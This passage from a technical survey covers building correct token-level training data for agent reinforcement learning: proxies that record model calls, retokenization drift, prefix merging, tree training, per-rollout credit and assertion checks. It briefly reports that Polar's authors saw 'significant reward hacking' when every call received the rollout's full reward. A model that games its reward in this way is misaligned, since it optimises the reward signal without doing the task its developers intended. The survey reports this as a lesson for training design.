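Restoring tokens before sampling changes what the agent reads, since an ordinary chat service would give the same model HAV + ING. That difference is minor, but a server that also keeps old reasoning creates the larger mismatch between training and deployment described earlier, unless the deployed agent also keeps its old reasoning.

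Fireworks offers both arrangements for this reason. Its incremental mode builds the prompt from stored tokens and new ones, and must run before inference. Fireworks allows this mode only for models whose added tokens and joins it has checked, and warns that a renderer made for ordinary fine-tuning doesn't automatically qualify. The default mode works from the full history. It can join the turns after the rollout if every call recorded the prompt tokens the sampler received, the tokens it drew and their log-probabilities.

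## Rebuilding training samples from recorded model calls

Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code build their own prompts and exchange messages with the model, so a trainer can't run them inside its own token loop. A session server can correct each prompt before generation. The alternative is to leave the prompts as the harness wrote them, record the tokens of every model call, and build the training samples after the rollout ends.

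### Recording each call

An agent harness normally has a setting for the address of its model service. A training team changes this to the address of a proxy, a server that passes each request to the sampler and each reply back to the harness. The harness needs no other change. For every call, the proxy stores the prompt tokens, the sampled tokens and their log-probabilities.

The inference engine has to supply the token IDs. vLLM has done this since version 0.10.2 for any request that sets `return_token_ids` to true. The response has two extra fields: `prompt_token_ids`, for the prompt after the chat template is applied, and `token_ids`, for the completion. Everything else stays in OpenAI's format, so existing agents still work. Before that version, the Agent Lightning team had to patch vLLM's server to get the IDs.

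*Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy for harnesses written for different providers. The proxy uses a request's address and headers to tell whether its format is OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's. It translates the request into one common format, asks the engine for log-probabilities, and translates the reply back. If a harness expects text to arrive piece by piece, the proxy waits for the complete response and then sends it in pieces, which makes it easier to capture every token.

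The training library rLLM uses a similar arrangement, in which a proxy writes the calls to a small database that the trainer reads later. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for deployed agents, in which the model learns from its ordinary workload.

Many rollouts run at once, so the proxy has to match each call to its rollout. *Agent Lightning v1.0* puts the rollout's ID in the address it gives the harness. The *Agent Workflow* documentation for AReaL, another training framework, describes giving each session its own access key.

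The harness may also resend a prompt after a connection fails, which leaves the proxy with two responses to it. *Agent Lightning v1.0* keeps only the latest response to each distinct prompt. This is reasonable for network failures, but it would also discard real samples if a harness requested several answers to one prompt to compare them.

Some agent libraries make a proxy unnecessary. He and Xie replaced the model component of one such library, Strands-Agents, with a component that exchanges tokens with the engine and keeps the IDs, mask and log-probabilities, and left the rest of the agent unchanged. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, and report that reward rose similarly at first with and without the exact tokens, but that training without them collapsed before step 50. Zong and colleagues reported a similar collapse for search agents. In both studies,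 other differences between the two pipelines may have contributed.

### A three-call rollout with one drifted boundary

Suppose the policy makes three calls. The first prompt has 1,000 tokens, each response has 200, and the harness adds 300 new tokens before the second and third calls. In the middle of its second response, after 100 tokens, the policy writes the word HAVING as H + AVING. When the harness sends the history back, the tokenizer encodes the word as HAV + ING. The proxy has these records:

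| Call | Prompt tokens | Response tokens | The word HAVING |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | absent |
| 2 | 1,500 | 200 | H + AVING in the response |
| 3 | 2,000 | 200 | HAV + ING in the prompt |

The second prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the first call. The third prompt doesn't begin with the tokens of the second call, although the text is the same. There are four common ways to turn these records into training data. All of them train on the same 600 sampled tokens:

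| Strategy | Sequences | Tokens processed | Context for the third response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train every call separately | 3 | 5,100 | HAV + ING, correct |
| Merge only where the prefix condition holds | 2 | 3,900 | HAV + ING, correct |
| Share prefixes in a tree | 1 tree | 2,300 | HAV + ING, correct |
| Put the sampled tokens back into the later prompt | 1 | 2,200 | H + AVING, wrong |

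The correct context for the third response is HAV + ING because that is what the sampler read before drawing it.

### Separate calls and merged calls

The simplest strategy is to train on every call separately. The Agent Lightning team used it in 2025, when vLLM's article described each model call as a separate sample "without stitching". Each sample pairs a response with the exact prompt the sampler received, even if the harness has summarized the history or deleted reasoning from it. But the trainer has to process the shared history again for every call. For five turns, by Prime Intellect's count, it processes 15 turn-lengths instead of 5, whether or not any boundary has drifted.

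*Agent Lightning v1.0* reduces this computation by merging two calls into one sequence where the prefix condition holds and starting another sequence where it doesn't. In the example, the first two calls form a sequence of 1,700 tokens and the third forms one of 2,200. The mask for the longer sequence is zero over its first 2,000 tokens, because the earlier responses are already in the other sequence and shouldn't enter the loss twice. The drifted word adds computation but doesn't make the update wrong.

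How much a break costs depends on where it falls. For five turns of equal length:

| Breaks | Turn-lengths processed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5 |
| After turn 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| After turn 4 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| After every turn | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 |

A drifted word normally causes only one break. If the example had a fourth call, its prompt would contain HAV + ING in the same place as the third prompt, because the tokenizer encodes the same text the same way each time. The fourth call could therefore extend the third call's sequence.

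Deleting reasoning can add much more computation, because if it happens between every pair of consecutive calls, none of them can be merged. Prime Intellect's training framework, PRIME-RL, also merges calls where it can and starts a new sample when reasoning has been deleted.

In the coding runs of *Agent Lightning v1.0*, merging left an average of 2.4 samples per rollout. The system uses merging instead of a tree mainly because merging needs no special attention code. But with merging, the number of samples varies between rollouts, which can change how much credit each token receives.

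### Computing a shared prefix once

The two merged sequences in the example still share their first 1,600 tokens, which are the second prompt and the first half of the second response. A tree stores these tokens once and then splits into two branches. One branch has the last 100 tokens of the response as sampled, beginning with H + AVING. The other has the re-encoded version of those 100 tokens, the harness's 300 new tokens and the third response. The tree therefore stores 1,600 + 100 + 600 = 2,300 tokens.

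The rest of the response after HAVING has the same token IDs on both branches, but the trainer still has to process it twice because the tokens before it differ. An attention mask lets each token attend only to earlier tokens on its own path, so the third response never attends to H + AVING.

*Tree Training* (2025) derives a loss that gives the same gradient as training all the paths separately and averaging them. If a token lies on $g_t$ of the tree's $K$ paths and has loss $\ell_t$, the total is

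$$L_{\text{tree}}=\sum_t \frac{g_t}{K}\,\ell_t(\theta).$$

Each sampled token should count once, but this average weights tokens by the share of paths they lie on. In the example, the first response lies on both paths and would get a weight of 1, while the third lies on only one and would get 1/2. Within the second response, the weight would fall from 1 to 1/2 at the word HAVING. The trainer can instead give every unique token the same weight, which *Tree Training* describes as an equally valid but different objective. The trainer must also mask the re-encoded copy of the second response.

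Where the paths separate, the last shared token is followed by H on one path and HAV on the other, so one output of the model has two possible targets, but only H belongs in the loss. The tree-based training system described in *HARTS* (2026) handles this by letting positions share a computation while each keeps its own target, advantage and mask.

Trees can also save work that merging can't, because they can combine different rollouts. Suppose eight rollouts of the same task share a prompt of 1,000 tokens and each continues for another 1,200 without a break. They total 17,600 tokens when trained separately but 10,600 in a tree, which includes the prompt only once. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes trees of this kind and gives a training speedup of up to 40 times. That maximum is for long agent rollouts with much shared context, so it doesn't measure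 how much retokenization alone slows training.

The savings depend on the hardware and the model. A large tree may not fit in a GPU's memory, and splitting it into smaller trees brings back some of the repeated work. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) avoids much of this by working through the tree one path at a time, so the memory needed for intermediate results depends on the longest path rather than the whole tree.

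Some newer models mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which creates a different problem. A linear-attention layer condenses the earlier text into a running state, which it normally updates in chunks of fixed length. If a branch starts in the middle of a chunk, the usual software has no saved state for the branch to continue from. *HARTS* gets the state by replaying the few tokens since the last chunk boundary.

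A related shortcut is possible when the reasoning in earlier responses is deleted before later turns. *Efficient Forward Pass for Agent RL*, by the developer who rewrote verl's masking code, treats processing each call separately as the correct baseline and tests two faster methods against it. The first processes a response with its reasoning, computes the loss, discards the stored results for that response, and then processes a version without reasoning as context for the next turn. The second puts both versions of every response into one sequence and uses an attention mask to hide the old reasoning from later turns.

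On a short conversation with Qwen3-4B, the first method matched the baseline's most likely next token at 110 of 111 response positions (99.1%), and the second at 109 (98.2%). The mismatches came from different numerical routines. Flash Attention 2, a widely used fast routine, doesn't accept custom masks, so it can't be used with the attention mask.

### Polar's prefix merging

Polar can train every call separately or use a strategy that Xu and colleagues call prefix merging. It groups calls by their messages and then compares tokens, but the token test is weaker than the prefix condition. If $p_m$ is the prompt of call $m$ and $|p_m|$ its length, the test is

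$$p_{m+1}[1:|p_m|]=p_m.$$

Polar checks that the new prompt begins with the previous prompt, but it doesn't compare the response that follows. It finds the first end-of-turn marker after the previous prompt, keeps the tokens after that marker, and puts the sampled response in front of them. If the response hit a length limit and has no end-of-turn marker, Polar also keeps the marker from the new prompt and masks it.

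For the three-call example, the result is

$$z=p_1\,\|\,a_1\,\|\,u_1\,\|\,a_2\,\|\,u_2\,\|\,a_3,$$

where $a_1$ to $a_3$ are the sampled responses and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the 300 new tokens before the second and third calls. The third prompt begins with the second, so all three calls join into one sequence of 2,200 tokens. The second response has its original H + AVING. But the third response now follows H + AVING too, although the sampler drew it after HAV + ING.

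Xu and colleagues state that every trained token matches what the policy sampled and that the loss mask excludes all other tokens. Both claims are true here, but neither is about the context.

The context error is small when only a token boundary has moved, but it can be much larger if the template deletes reasoning. Suppose the template removes the first response's reasoning from the second prompt. The second prompt may still begin with the first prompt, because the deletion happens after that point. Polar's token test would then pass, and the full first response, including its reasoning, would be put back into the context of the second response.

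Some templates can prevent this because they write the marker that opens the reasoning at the end of the prompt. Deleting the reasoning then also changes the old prompt, so the test fails. Polar's comparison of messages might also separate the calls, depending on how it treats reasoning.

Prefix merging is much faster than training on each call separately. Over the same three training steps, with the same model and hardware, it reduced the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2. The GPUs that generate rollouts were busy 88% of the time instead of 20%, because they spent less time waiting for the trainer. But the comparison doesn't include a run that merges only under the full prefix condition. If few boundaries drifted, such a run would have saved nearly as much time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from putting sampled tokens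 back.

The two strategies also led to different behaviour. When Xu and colleagues trained on every call separately and gave each one the rollout's full reward, they saw "significant reward hacking". They attribute this to how credit was divided, since a rollout with many calls produced many rewarded samples. The result is a reason to assign rewards carefully, but it isn't evidence that separate calls have the wrong context.

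All of Polar's main training runs used prefix merging. They raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that Qwen3.5-4B solved from 3.8% to 26.4% in the Codex harness, and from 29.8% to 34.6% in Claude Code, so a policy can learn a great deal from merged samples. The runs also used truncated importance sampling, the capped ratio of trainer to sampler probabilities described earlier. Because Polar stores the sampler's log-probabilities, this ratio can partly correct for a context error. The results don't show how well prefix merging works without this correction.

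### Who puts tokens back, and when

As described earlier, *Agent Lightning v1.0* objects that putting sampled tokens back gives the next response the wrong context during training. This is correct when the replacement is made after generation.

The paper raises this objection against two other frameworks, AReaL and verl's Uni-Agent. It says both keep the earlier tokens in a buffer in the proxy. When a new request's text matches the history, they replace the re-encoded response with the buffered tokens. But if the proxy makes this replacement before generation, the trainer's context is correct.

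The frameworks' documentation suggests that this happens. According to Uni-Agent's *Gateway and Trajectories*, the proxy encodes only the new tool results between turns and forwards requests to the inference engine as tokens. It also builds the training data from its token buffers, which the page warns developers not to bypass. The page doesn't describe the replacement step, but its account suggests that the engine receives the buffered tokens.

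According to AReaL, the tokens sent to the engine are exactly the ones used to compute gradients. Its documentation describes two ways to export a rollout. One returns every call separately, so nothing has to be reassembled. The other returns only the final call of each conversation branch, and the documentation limits it to linear conversations whose token sequences match. That limit matters because AReaL links calls by comparing messages, and in the three-call example the messages would match even though the tokens might not.

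Judging by their own descriptions, the objection doesn't seem to apply to the two frameworks named in it, but it does apply to Polar. *Agent Lightning v1.0* lists Polar among the systems that don't make the replacement. Polar's proxy leaves the prompt unchanged, but its sample builder restores the sampled tokens afterwards.

A narrower disagreement remains over whether to replace tokens before generation. Agent Lightning keeps no buffer in its proxy so that the policy reads the same prompts in training as in deployment. The difference a buffer would create is minor when only a token boundary has moved, and a team can remove it by deploying the agent with the same kind of proxy.

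### Boundary repairs in a terminal agent

Yang and colleagues put sampled tokens back under stricter rules when they trained their terminal agent. At each boundary, their software tries a series of tests from strictest to loosest and uses the first one that passes. The first three are:

| Case | Test | What the software does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | The new prompt begins with all the tokens so far | Adds the rest of the new prompt as context |
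| Normalized | It does so after leaving out up to 96 prompt tokens and up to 16 response tokens | Makes the smallest repair that works |
| Retokenized | The response has the same text but different tokens | Keeps the sampled tokens and adds only what follows the re-encoded copy |

The limit of 96 tokens is the length of a piece of template text that the prompts share. Leaving out up to 96 tokens from the prompt and up to 16 from the response gives 97 × 17 = 1,649 combinations, which is few enough to check.

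The example's second boundary falls under the retokenized case. The software would keep H + AVING as the trained tokens, discard HAV + ING, and place the third response after H + AVING. This is the same context error as in Polar, but the retokenized case requires equal text, so it can't restore deleted reasoning. Yang and colleagues also fixed their chat templates so that new messages wouldn't change old ones.

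An audit checked the result on 1,402 samples from a production run. For every boundary, it located the sampled response inside the next prompt and compared the two. It then counted the trained tokens that were re-encoded or were placeholders, which made up 0.0000% of all trained tokens.

This is good evidence that the software worked as intended, since a bug in any of the repairs could have put a wrong token into the loss. But the software is designed never to train on a re-encoded token, so the share should be zero however many boundaries drift. In the three-call example, the same audit would find no drift in the 600 trained tokens, although 200 of them have the wrong context. Yang and colleagues call such re-encodings harmless, which is true of the training targets but untested for the responses that follow the re-encoded text.

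The gap between the trainer's and the sampler's log-probabilities, averaged over the trained tokens, was 0.021 without the corrections and 0.013 with them. These gaps correspond to typical relative differences in probability of about 2.1% and 1.3%.

The 0.008 improvement can't be attributed to the token corrections alone, because the comparison changed two things at once. The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that selects 8 of them for each token. A tiny rounding difference can make the trainer's router select different experts from the sampler's, so Yang and colleagues recorded the sampler's selections and replayed them in the trainer. They switched this replay and the token corrections on and off together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

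The remaining gap of 0.013 also has several sources. Generation ran one update behind training, so part of the gap is the policy's actual change in that update. The rest includes rounding and any context errors from the retokenized case. Because the gap is small, context errors are unlikely to have a large effect on average. They could still be large at a few positions, since a rollout has about ten thousand trained tokens and most of them may follow an unchanged context.

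## How splitting a rollout changes the credit its tokens receive

A trainer that merges calls only when the prefix condition holds gets every token, context and mask right, but the number of training samples it builds from a rollout depends on where the tokenizer moved a boundary. Each sample inherits the rollout's reward. If the trainer counts samples when it should count rollouts, one re-encoded word can change how strongly the reward reinforces or discourages every token in the batch.

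### A success counted three times

*Agent Lightning v1.0* gives an example with two rollouts of the same task. One succeeds, with a reward of 1, and breaks into three samples. The other fails, with a reward of 0, and stays whole. GRPO's baseline is the mean reward of the group, which the trainer can compute in two ways:

$$b_{\text{rollout}}=\frac{1+0}{2}=\frac12,\qquad b_{\text{sample}}=\frac{1+1+1+0}{4}=\frac34.$$

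Subtracting each baseline from the rewards gives these advantages:

| Baseline | Success | Failure | Success, divided by standard deviation | Failure, divided by standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per rollout | +1/2 | −1/2 | +1 | −1 |
| Per sample | +1/4 | −3/4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

With the per-sample baseline, a token in the failed rollout has an advantage three times as large in magnitude as a token in the successful one. If the failed rollout had split into three samples instead, the baseline would be 1/4 and tokens in the successful rollout would have the larger advantage. If both rollouts had split into three, the baseline would still be 1/2, so the imbalance arises only when rollouts split unevenly.

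A baseline normally adds no bias, because the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability averages to zero. That argument requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the rollout's own tokens, but here it does, because those tokens determine whether the rollout splits. Suppose the successful rollout was split because the policy wrote HAVING as H + AVING. Its advantage is +1/4, while the same text written with canonical tokens would have kept the rollout whole and received +1/2.

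*Agent Lightning v1.0* argues that the baseline should be per-rollout because retokenization is incidental. It applies the same argument to summaries and sub-agents, since they are internal operations of the harness and shouldn't change the baseline for a whole group. It leaves open how to divide credit among the samples of one rollout, some of which may have contributed more than others.

### Averaging over tokens, samples or rollouts

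The trainer also has to combine the losses of all these samples into one number. Let rollout $i$ have $N_i$ samples, let sample $j$ of that rollout have $L_{ij}$ trained tokens, and let $\ell_{ijt}$ be the loss of one token. For a batch of $R$ rollouts, the loss can be an average over all tokens,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{tokens}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j,t}\ell_{ijt}}{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}},$$

an average over samples,

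$$\mathcal L_{\text{samples}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i N_i}\sum_{i,j}\frac{1}{L_{ij}}\sum_t \ell_{ijt},$$

or an average over rollouts,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rollouts}}=\frac1R\sum_i\frac{\sum_{j,t}\ell_{ijt}}{\sum_j L_{ij}}.$$

In all three, $L_{ij}$ has to leave out tool tokens, which would otherwise dilute the policy's own.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* illustrates the formulas with three rollouts. Rollout A has samples of 50 and 100 tokens, B has three samples of 30, and C has a single sample of 40. Each token then has the following weight:

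| Sample | Average over tokens | Average over samples | Average over rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first 50 tokens | 1/280 | 1/300 | 1/450 |
| A, last 100 tokens | 1/280 | 1/600 | 1/450 |
| B, each sample of 30 | 1/280 | 1/180 | 1/270 |
| C, 40 tokens | 1/280 | 1/240 | 1/120 |

Adding up the weights gives each rollout's share of the batch:

| Rollout | Average over tokens | Average over samples | Average over rollouts |
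| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 54% | 33% | 33% |
| B | 32% | 50% | 33% |
| C | 14% | 17% | 33% |

The last two columns would be identical if no rollout had split. Under the average over samples, the splits therefore halve the weight of C's tokens, from 1/120 to 1/240, although nothing about C has changed. They also raise the weight of B's tokens by half. Within A, a token before the break counts twice as much as one after it, only because the break came a third of the way through.

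*Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a search agent that compresses its own context. If one of $N$ rollouts is split into $K$ segments and the others stay whole, the weight of each unsplit rollout falls from $1/N$ to $1/(K+N-1)$. With eight rollouts and five segments, it falls from 1/8 to 1/12.

Splits affect neither the average over tokens nor the average over rollouts, so a team has to choose between them for other reasons. The average over tokens gives long rollouts most of the weight, while the average over rollouts gives each token in C 3.75 times the weight of a token in A. *Agent Lightning v1.0* prefers the average over rollouts because it reports that a batch with many long failures could destabilize the average over tokens late in training.

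Neither choice helps when the objective computes one importance ratio per sequence, as in *Traverse*. Suppose the log ratio averages 0.3 over A's first 50 tokens and 0 over the other 100. The unbroken rollout has a ratio of $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$, which is within a clipping limit of 1.2. If the rollout is split after the first 50 tokens, the first sample has a ratio of $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$, which exceeds the limit, so its tokens get no gradient when the advantage is positive. To prevent this, the trainer would have to compute the ratio over all of a rollout's samples together.

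All samples from a rollout should also stay in the same optimizer step. *Agent Lightning v1.0* points out that the trainer would otherwise evaluate parts of one rollout under different versions of the policy. Each sample therefore needs a rollout label and a task label, and the trainer must keep both when it packs samples into batches.

### Three runs of a coding agent

*Agent Lightning v1.0* tests these rules by training Qwen3.5-9B to repair software. The tasks come from SWE-smith, a collection of bugs that its developers introduced into real Python repositories. After filtering, about 6,000 tasks remained for training and 400 for testing. The figures given earlier, 36% of rollouts left whole and an average of 2.41 samples per rollout, come from the run that used both per-rollout rules. A per-sample rule would therefore have affected most of the data.

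The best validation rewards were:

| Advantage | Loss | Best validation reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per sample | average over tokens | 35.0% |
| Per rollout | average over tokens | 33.1% |
| Per rollout | average over rollouts | 38.2% |

The combination that *Agent Lightning v1.0* recommends did best. But correcting the advantage alone lowered the reward by 1.9 points, although the argument about baselines implies that it should raise the reward. The policy's entropy also grew faster in that run than in the third. *Agent Lightning v1.0* suggests that the corrected advantages increase entropy and that averaging over rollouts controls this increase.

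These differences may be due to chance. Each setting has only one curve, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. If each checkpoint attempted the 400 test tasks once, the standard error would be about 2.4 points for a single score and 3.4 points for the difference between two independent scores. Using the same tasks for every run should reduce the second figure somewhat. Taking the best point on each curve adds noise, and so does training itself, as Dong and Qin's control runs showed for a much smaller model.

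Even if the differences are real, they don't show that splitting hurt the results. Averaging over tokens and averaging over rollouts both ignore splits, so the change that took the result from 33.1% to 38.2% was in how the loss treats long rollouts. None of the runs averaged over samples, which is the rule the paper criticizes. Only the correction to the advantage removed an effect of splitting, and the reward fell after it.

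Length could explain the middle result. Suppose a success has 100 tokens in one sample, while a failure has 300 tokens in three samples of 100. Multiplying each token's weight by its advantage and adding up over the rollout gives the total push:

| Advantage | Loss | Success | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per sample | average over tokens | +3/16 | −3/16 |
| Per rollout | average over tokens | +1/8 | −3/8 |
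| Per rollout | average over rollouts | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Per sample | average over rollouts | +3/8 | −1/8 |

In the first row, the two rules offset each other. The failure has three times as many tokens, but its three samples also lower the baseline, which makes its advantage smaller in magnitude. Correcting only the advantage removes this offset, so the long failure has three times the push of the success. This would fit the paper's observation that long failures destabilize the average over tokens, but the explanation depends on failed rollouts being longer and splitting more often, which the paper doesn't report.

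The first run may also have trained on every call separately, since *Agent Lightning v1.0* mentions merging calls only for the two runs with per-rollout advantages. If so, each rollout counted toward its baseline once per model call, a much larger distortion than an average of 2.41 samples would cause.

After training, the policy from the third run solved 56.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 41.8% before. A policy can therefore improve a great deal when both rules work per rollout. The other two runs have no such score, so the gain doesn't show which rule is better. Comparing the rules would take several runs of each setting, including the combination in the last row and an average over samples.

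### Training on only some of the samples

Ma and colleagues avoid the weighting problem by training only on the last segment of each rollout, so each rollout contributes one sample however often the agent compressed its context. They report that training on all segments was unstable and kept the agent from learning when to use its memory tool. They attribute this to the changed weighting and to misplaced credit, because if a rollout succeeded only after the agent discarded a misleading line of search, the final reward would reinforce that search too.

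Their remedy removes both problems at once, so we can't tell from its success which one caused the instability. Like freezing a rewritten history, it also gives the policy no direct credit for what it chose to keep in its summaries. Ma and colleagues reply that the agent still indirectly learns when to compress, because a segment that overflows the context becomes the last one and receives a penalty.

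The method suits deliberate compression better than accidental splits. If a word that retokenized differently split a 40-turn rollout just before its final turn, training on only the last segment would discard 39 turns of correct data.

*Memory as Action* (2025), another paper on agents that edit their own context, draws its training segments from the rollouts in turn. This limits how much a rollout with many segments can outweigh the others, but it leaves some segments unused.

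### Which frameworks use which rule

*Agent Lightning v1.0* reports that, as of July 2026, verl's Uni-Agent and Polar computed advantages per rollout, while slime and AReaL computed them per sample. Most frameworks still used loss formulas from when every rollout was one sample, but slime averaged the loss over rollouts. By this account, slime combined per-sample advantages with a per-rollout loss average, which is the only combination in the table of total pushes that the three coding runs didn't test.

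In *Add trajectory-level deduplication for GRPO advantage normalization*, zzjweb (January 2026) pointed out that Agent Lightning had inherited verl's baseline, which treats every sample as independent, so rollouts with more turns had more weight. The proposed code added an option to count each rollout once but kept the old behaviour as the default. Version 1.0 of Agent Lightning computes both the advantage and the loss per rollout.

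Polar used per-rollout advantages, but its developers, Xu and colleagues, still blamed the reward hacking described earlier partly on the lack of normalization by session, their term for a rollout. They planned to add examples and tools for session normalization.

Other projects take the baseline over rollouts too. rLLM's *RL Algorithms for Agents* describes a method that computes the advantage once, on the final step of each rollout, and copies it to all earlier steps. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, subtracts the mean over 16 rollouts of the same task. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that would amplify noise in groups where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. *Miles v0.1* adjusts the loss for a varying number of samples to keep the gradient's size consistent, but doesn't give the formula.

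Slime's *Agentic RL Training Roadmap* supports what *Agent Lightning v1.0* reports about slime's loss. According to the roadmap, samples from the same rollout share an ID, and the trainer keeps them together when it divides the batch into steps and adds up the loss. The roadmap doesn't mention the baseline.

A proposed correction to slime's code describes a worse error there than counting samples. haoyang9804, in *Fix RolloutManager reward normalization for uneven rollout groups*, found that when tasks had different numbers of samples, the code normalized all the rewards in the batch together. In the example, task A has two samples, with rewards of 1 and 3, and task B has one, with a reward of 5:

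| Sample | Reward | Normalized within each task | Normalized across the batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first | 1 | −0.71 | −1 |
| A, second | 3 | +0.71 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | +1 |

The better of A's two samples gets zero advantage, and B gets a positive advantage only because it shared a batch with A. The run continues because all the values are finite. The proposed correction groups the rewards by task but still counts every sample, so the successful rollout that was split into three samples would again produce a baseline of 3/4. A team can replace the rule with its own. For example, *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) trains computer-use agents with slime and takes the mean and standard deviation over each task's rollouts.

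## Checks that the right tokens are being trained

Since these errors rarely stop a training run, a team has to look for them deliberately. The easiest checks need only a tokenizer and can run before training starts. Later checks examine each rollout, and then the probabilities the trainer computes.

### Round trips on awkward tool calls

Prime Intellect's library has a test that starts from a structured assistant message with text, reasoning and tool calls. The test renders a conversation containing the message, extracts the message's tokens, parses them and checks that the result is equivalent to the original. This catches mismatches between the renderer and the parser, such as when one of them drops an empty parameter.

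This test can miss the change from "false" to "False" described earlier, because it starts from a message and not from sampled text. Catching that change takes a second round trip in the opposite direction:

| Starting point | Steps | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Python boolean False | render as "False", parse | the same boolean, so the test passes |
| The sampled text "false" | parse to a boolean, render | "False", so the test fails |

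The second failure matters only if the harness builds the next prompt by rendering the parsed messages again. If it does, training is likely to have a token mismatch.

Ordinary calls rarely fail either test, so the examples should be awkward:

| Example | Possible failure |
| --- | --- |
| The text "007" as an argument | The parser turns it into the number 7 |
| Quotation marks, backslashes and newlines | The template escapes them twice |
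| A control token's name inside an argument | The parser ends the call too early |
| Two calls in one turn | The parser loses one or swaps them |
| A call cut off halfway | The parser invents the rest |

A parser's output can also depend on how the text is split when it arrives. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, reports errors in parsers that assumed each piece of streamed output contained one token. When a piece contained several, the parser silently dropped any text after a control token in that piece, and the result looked as if the model had misused its control tokens. In training, this could give a correct tool call a low reward. A good test therefore feeds the parser the same response one token at a time, in larger pieces and all at once, and checks that the result is the same each time.

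Poolside also found a parser that searched the whole prompt for the end of the model's reasoning. Reasoning from an earlier turn could make it treat the current reasoning as finished. A test conversation needs at least one earlier turn with reasoning to catch this bug.

### Replaying fixed conversations

The template test described earlier checks that a tool reply leaves the preceding tokens unchanged, but it doesn't check the join between old and new tokens. Before the first rollout, verl now tests this join. Each worker process runs a few fixed conversations through the code that adds new messages, then compares the tokens at every turn boundary with those from rendering the whole conversation in one pass. If any differ, the run stops and prints the decoded tokens.

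An earlier version of verl made its comparison at the end of each rollout and only logged a warning. The new check finds a bad boundary before it wastes any training time, but its fixed conversations contain none of the odd output that a real policy produces.

The default setting stops the run at any boundary difference, while a more lenient one only warns if the difference is whitespace. Qwen's template puts a newline after each end-of-turn marker, and because a newline is whitespace, the lenient setting would let a run continue when that newline is missing. The check also skips any agent code, including custom agents, that doesn't declare that it adds tool or user messages.

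### Assertions on every rollout

The following code requires the sampler's record of each call. `trained_calls` contains the calls whose responses the model should train on in this sample, and `start` is the position where a response begins.

```
assert len(tokens) == len(mask) == len(logprobs)
assert all(m in (0, 1) for m in mask)
assert sum(mask) > 0
assert all((m == 1) == (lp is not None)
           for m, lp in zip(mask, logprobs))

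for call in trained_calls:
    s = call.start
    e = s + len(call.response_ids)
    assert tokens[:s]  == call.prompt_ids
    assert tokens[s:e] == call.response_ids
```

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends assertions similar to the first three. The length test would have caught the worst case of the TRL bug, where the mask had 74 entries for 43 tokens. It would have missed the smaller cases, in which the faulty formula kept the lengths equal.

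In Verma's example of an empty mask, Qwen3.5's chat template lacks the tags that TRL uses to find the assistant's text, so an option to train only on that text either raises an error or returns a mask of zeros. If the mask is all zeros, supervised training continues but the model learns nothing. Verma advises checking the mask that an option produces instead of trusting the option's name.

The fourth assertion checks that the mask is one exactly where the sampler returned a log-probability, which is how Yang and colleagues define their mask. It catches a tool reply included in the loss, a missing end-of-turn marker and a mask padded on the wrong side. Positions without a log-probability need an empty value instead of the usual zero, because a token sampled with probability one also has a log-probability of zero.

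The loop compares token IDs. In the calculator rollout, it checks that the first 36 tokens match the first prompt, the next 21 match the sampled call, and the first 76 match the second prompt. This catches wrong contexts as well as wrong targets, including the sampled tokens that Polar puts back after generation. The zero-drift audit by Yang and colleagues covered only the trained tokens. The loop needs an exception for software that deliberately replaces a sampled marker, as Miles does for GLM-4.7.

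TorchRL has a weaker built-in test. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo* raises an error if the trainer's and sampler's log-probabilities have different shapes, and suggests that the masking settings may disagree. But the library defaults to the single-turn mask because it can't guarantee that an assistant mask is available. If a team uses this default everywhere in a run with tools, the shapes match, so the test raises no error even though tool output can enter the loss.

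Tests should also check the shape of the loss array. Verma describes a bug in TRL that affected objectives with one importance ratio per sequence. These objectives produced one loss value per sequence, and under some settings TRL broadcast that value across the whole token mask. This multiplied each advantage by the sequence's token count, so a 2,000-token response got ten times the weight of a 200-token one.

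### Filters that change the mask later

The trainer can still introduce errors into a correct rollout when it pads the rollout, packs it into a batch or splits it across GPUs. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by applying the same offsets to all the per-token lists at every stage. A team can also repeat the assertions on the final batch, but a filter may have legitimately changed the mask by then.

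For example, verl's *Rollout Correction* describes an option that masks out tokens or sequences whose importance ratio falls outside a chosen range. A sampled token may then have a mask of zero, so the fourth assertion can only require that every token with a mask of one has a log-probability.

A filter can also remove far more than a team expects. Verma turned on an option that excludes rollouts cut off at the length limit. Long rollouts were normal for that task, so the option discarded most of the batch. Learning stalled, and the loss did not show why. The non-empty test passes even if only one token remains, so the training log should include the share of sampled tokens that reach the loss.

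Dropping every rollout that fails an assertion would create a similar problem. Long rollouts are more likely to contain a re-encoded word, so the remaining batch would be skewed toward short ones. Yang and colleagues similarly treat a missing record of which experts the model chose as a hard error, because dropping those samples would make the batch depend on whether the recording had worked.

### Reading the trained text

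Verma also recommends decoding a rollout with its mask and checking by eye that it selects only the assistant's text, which takes about thirty seconds. For the calculator's final answer, a reader might see:

| Decoded text with a mask of one | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
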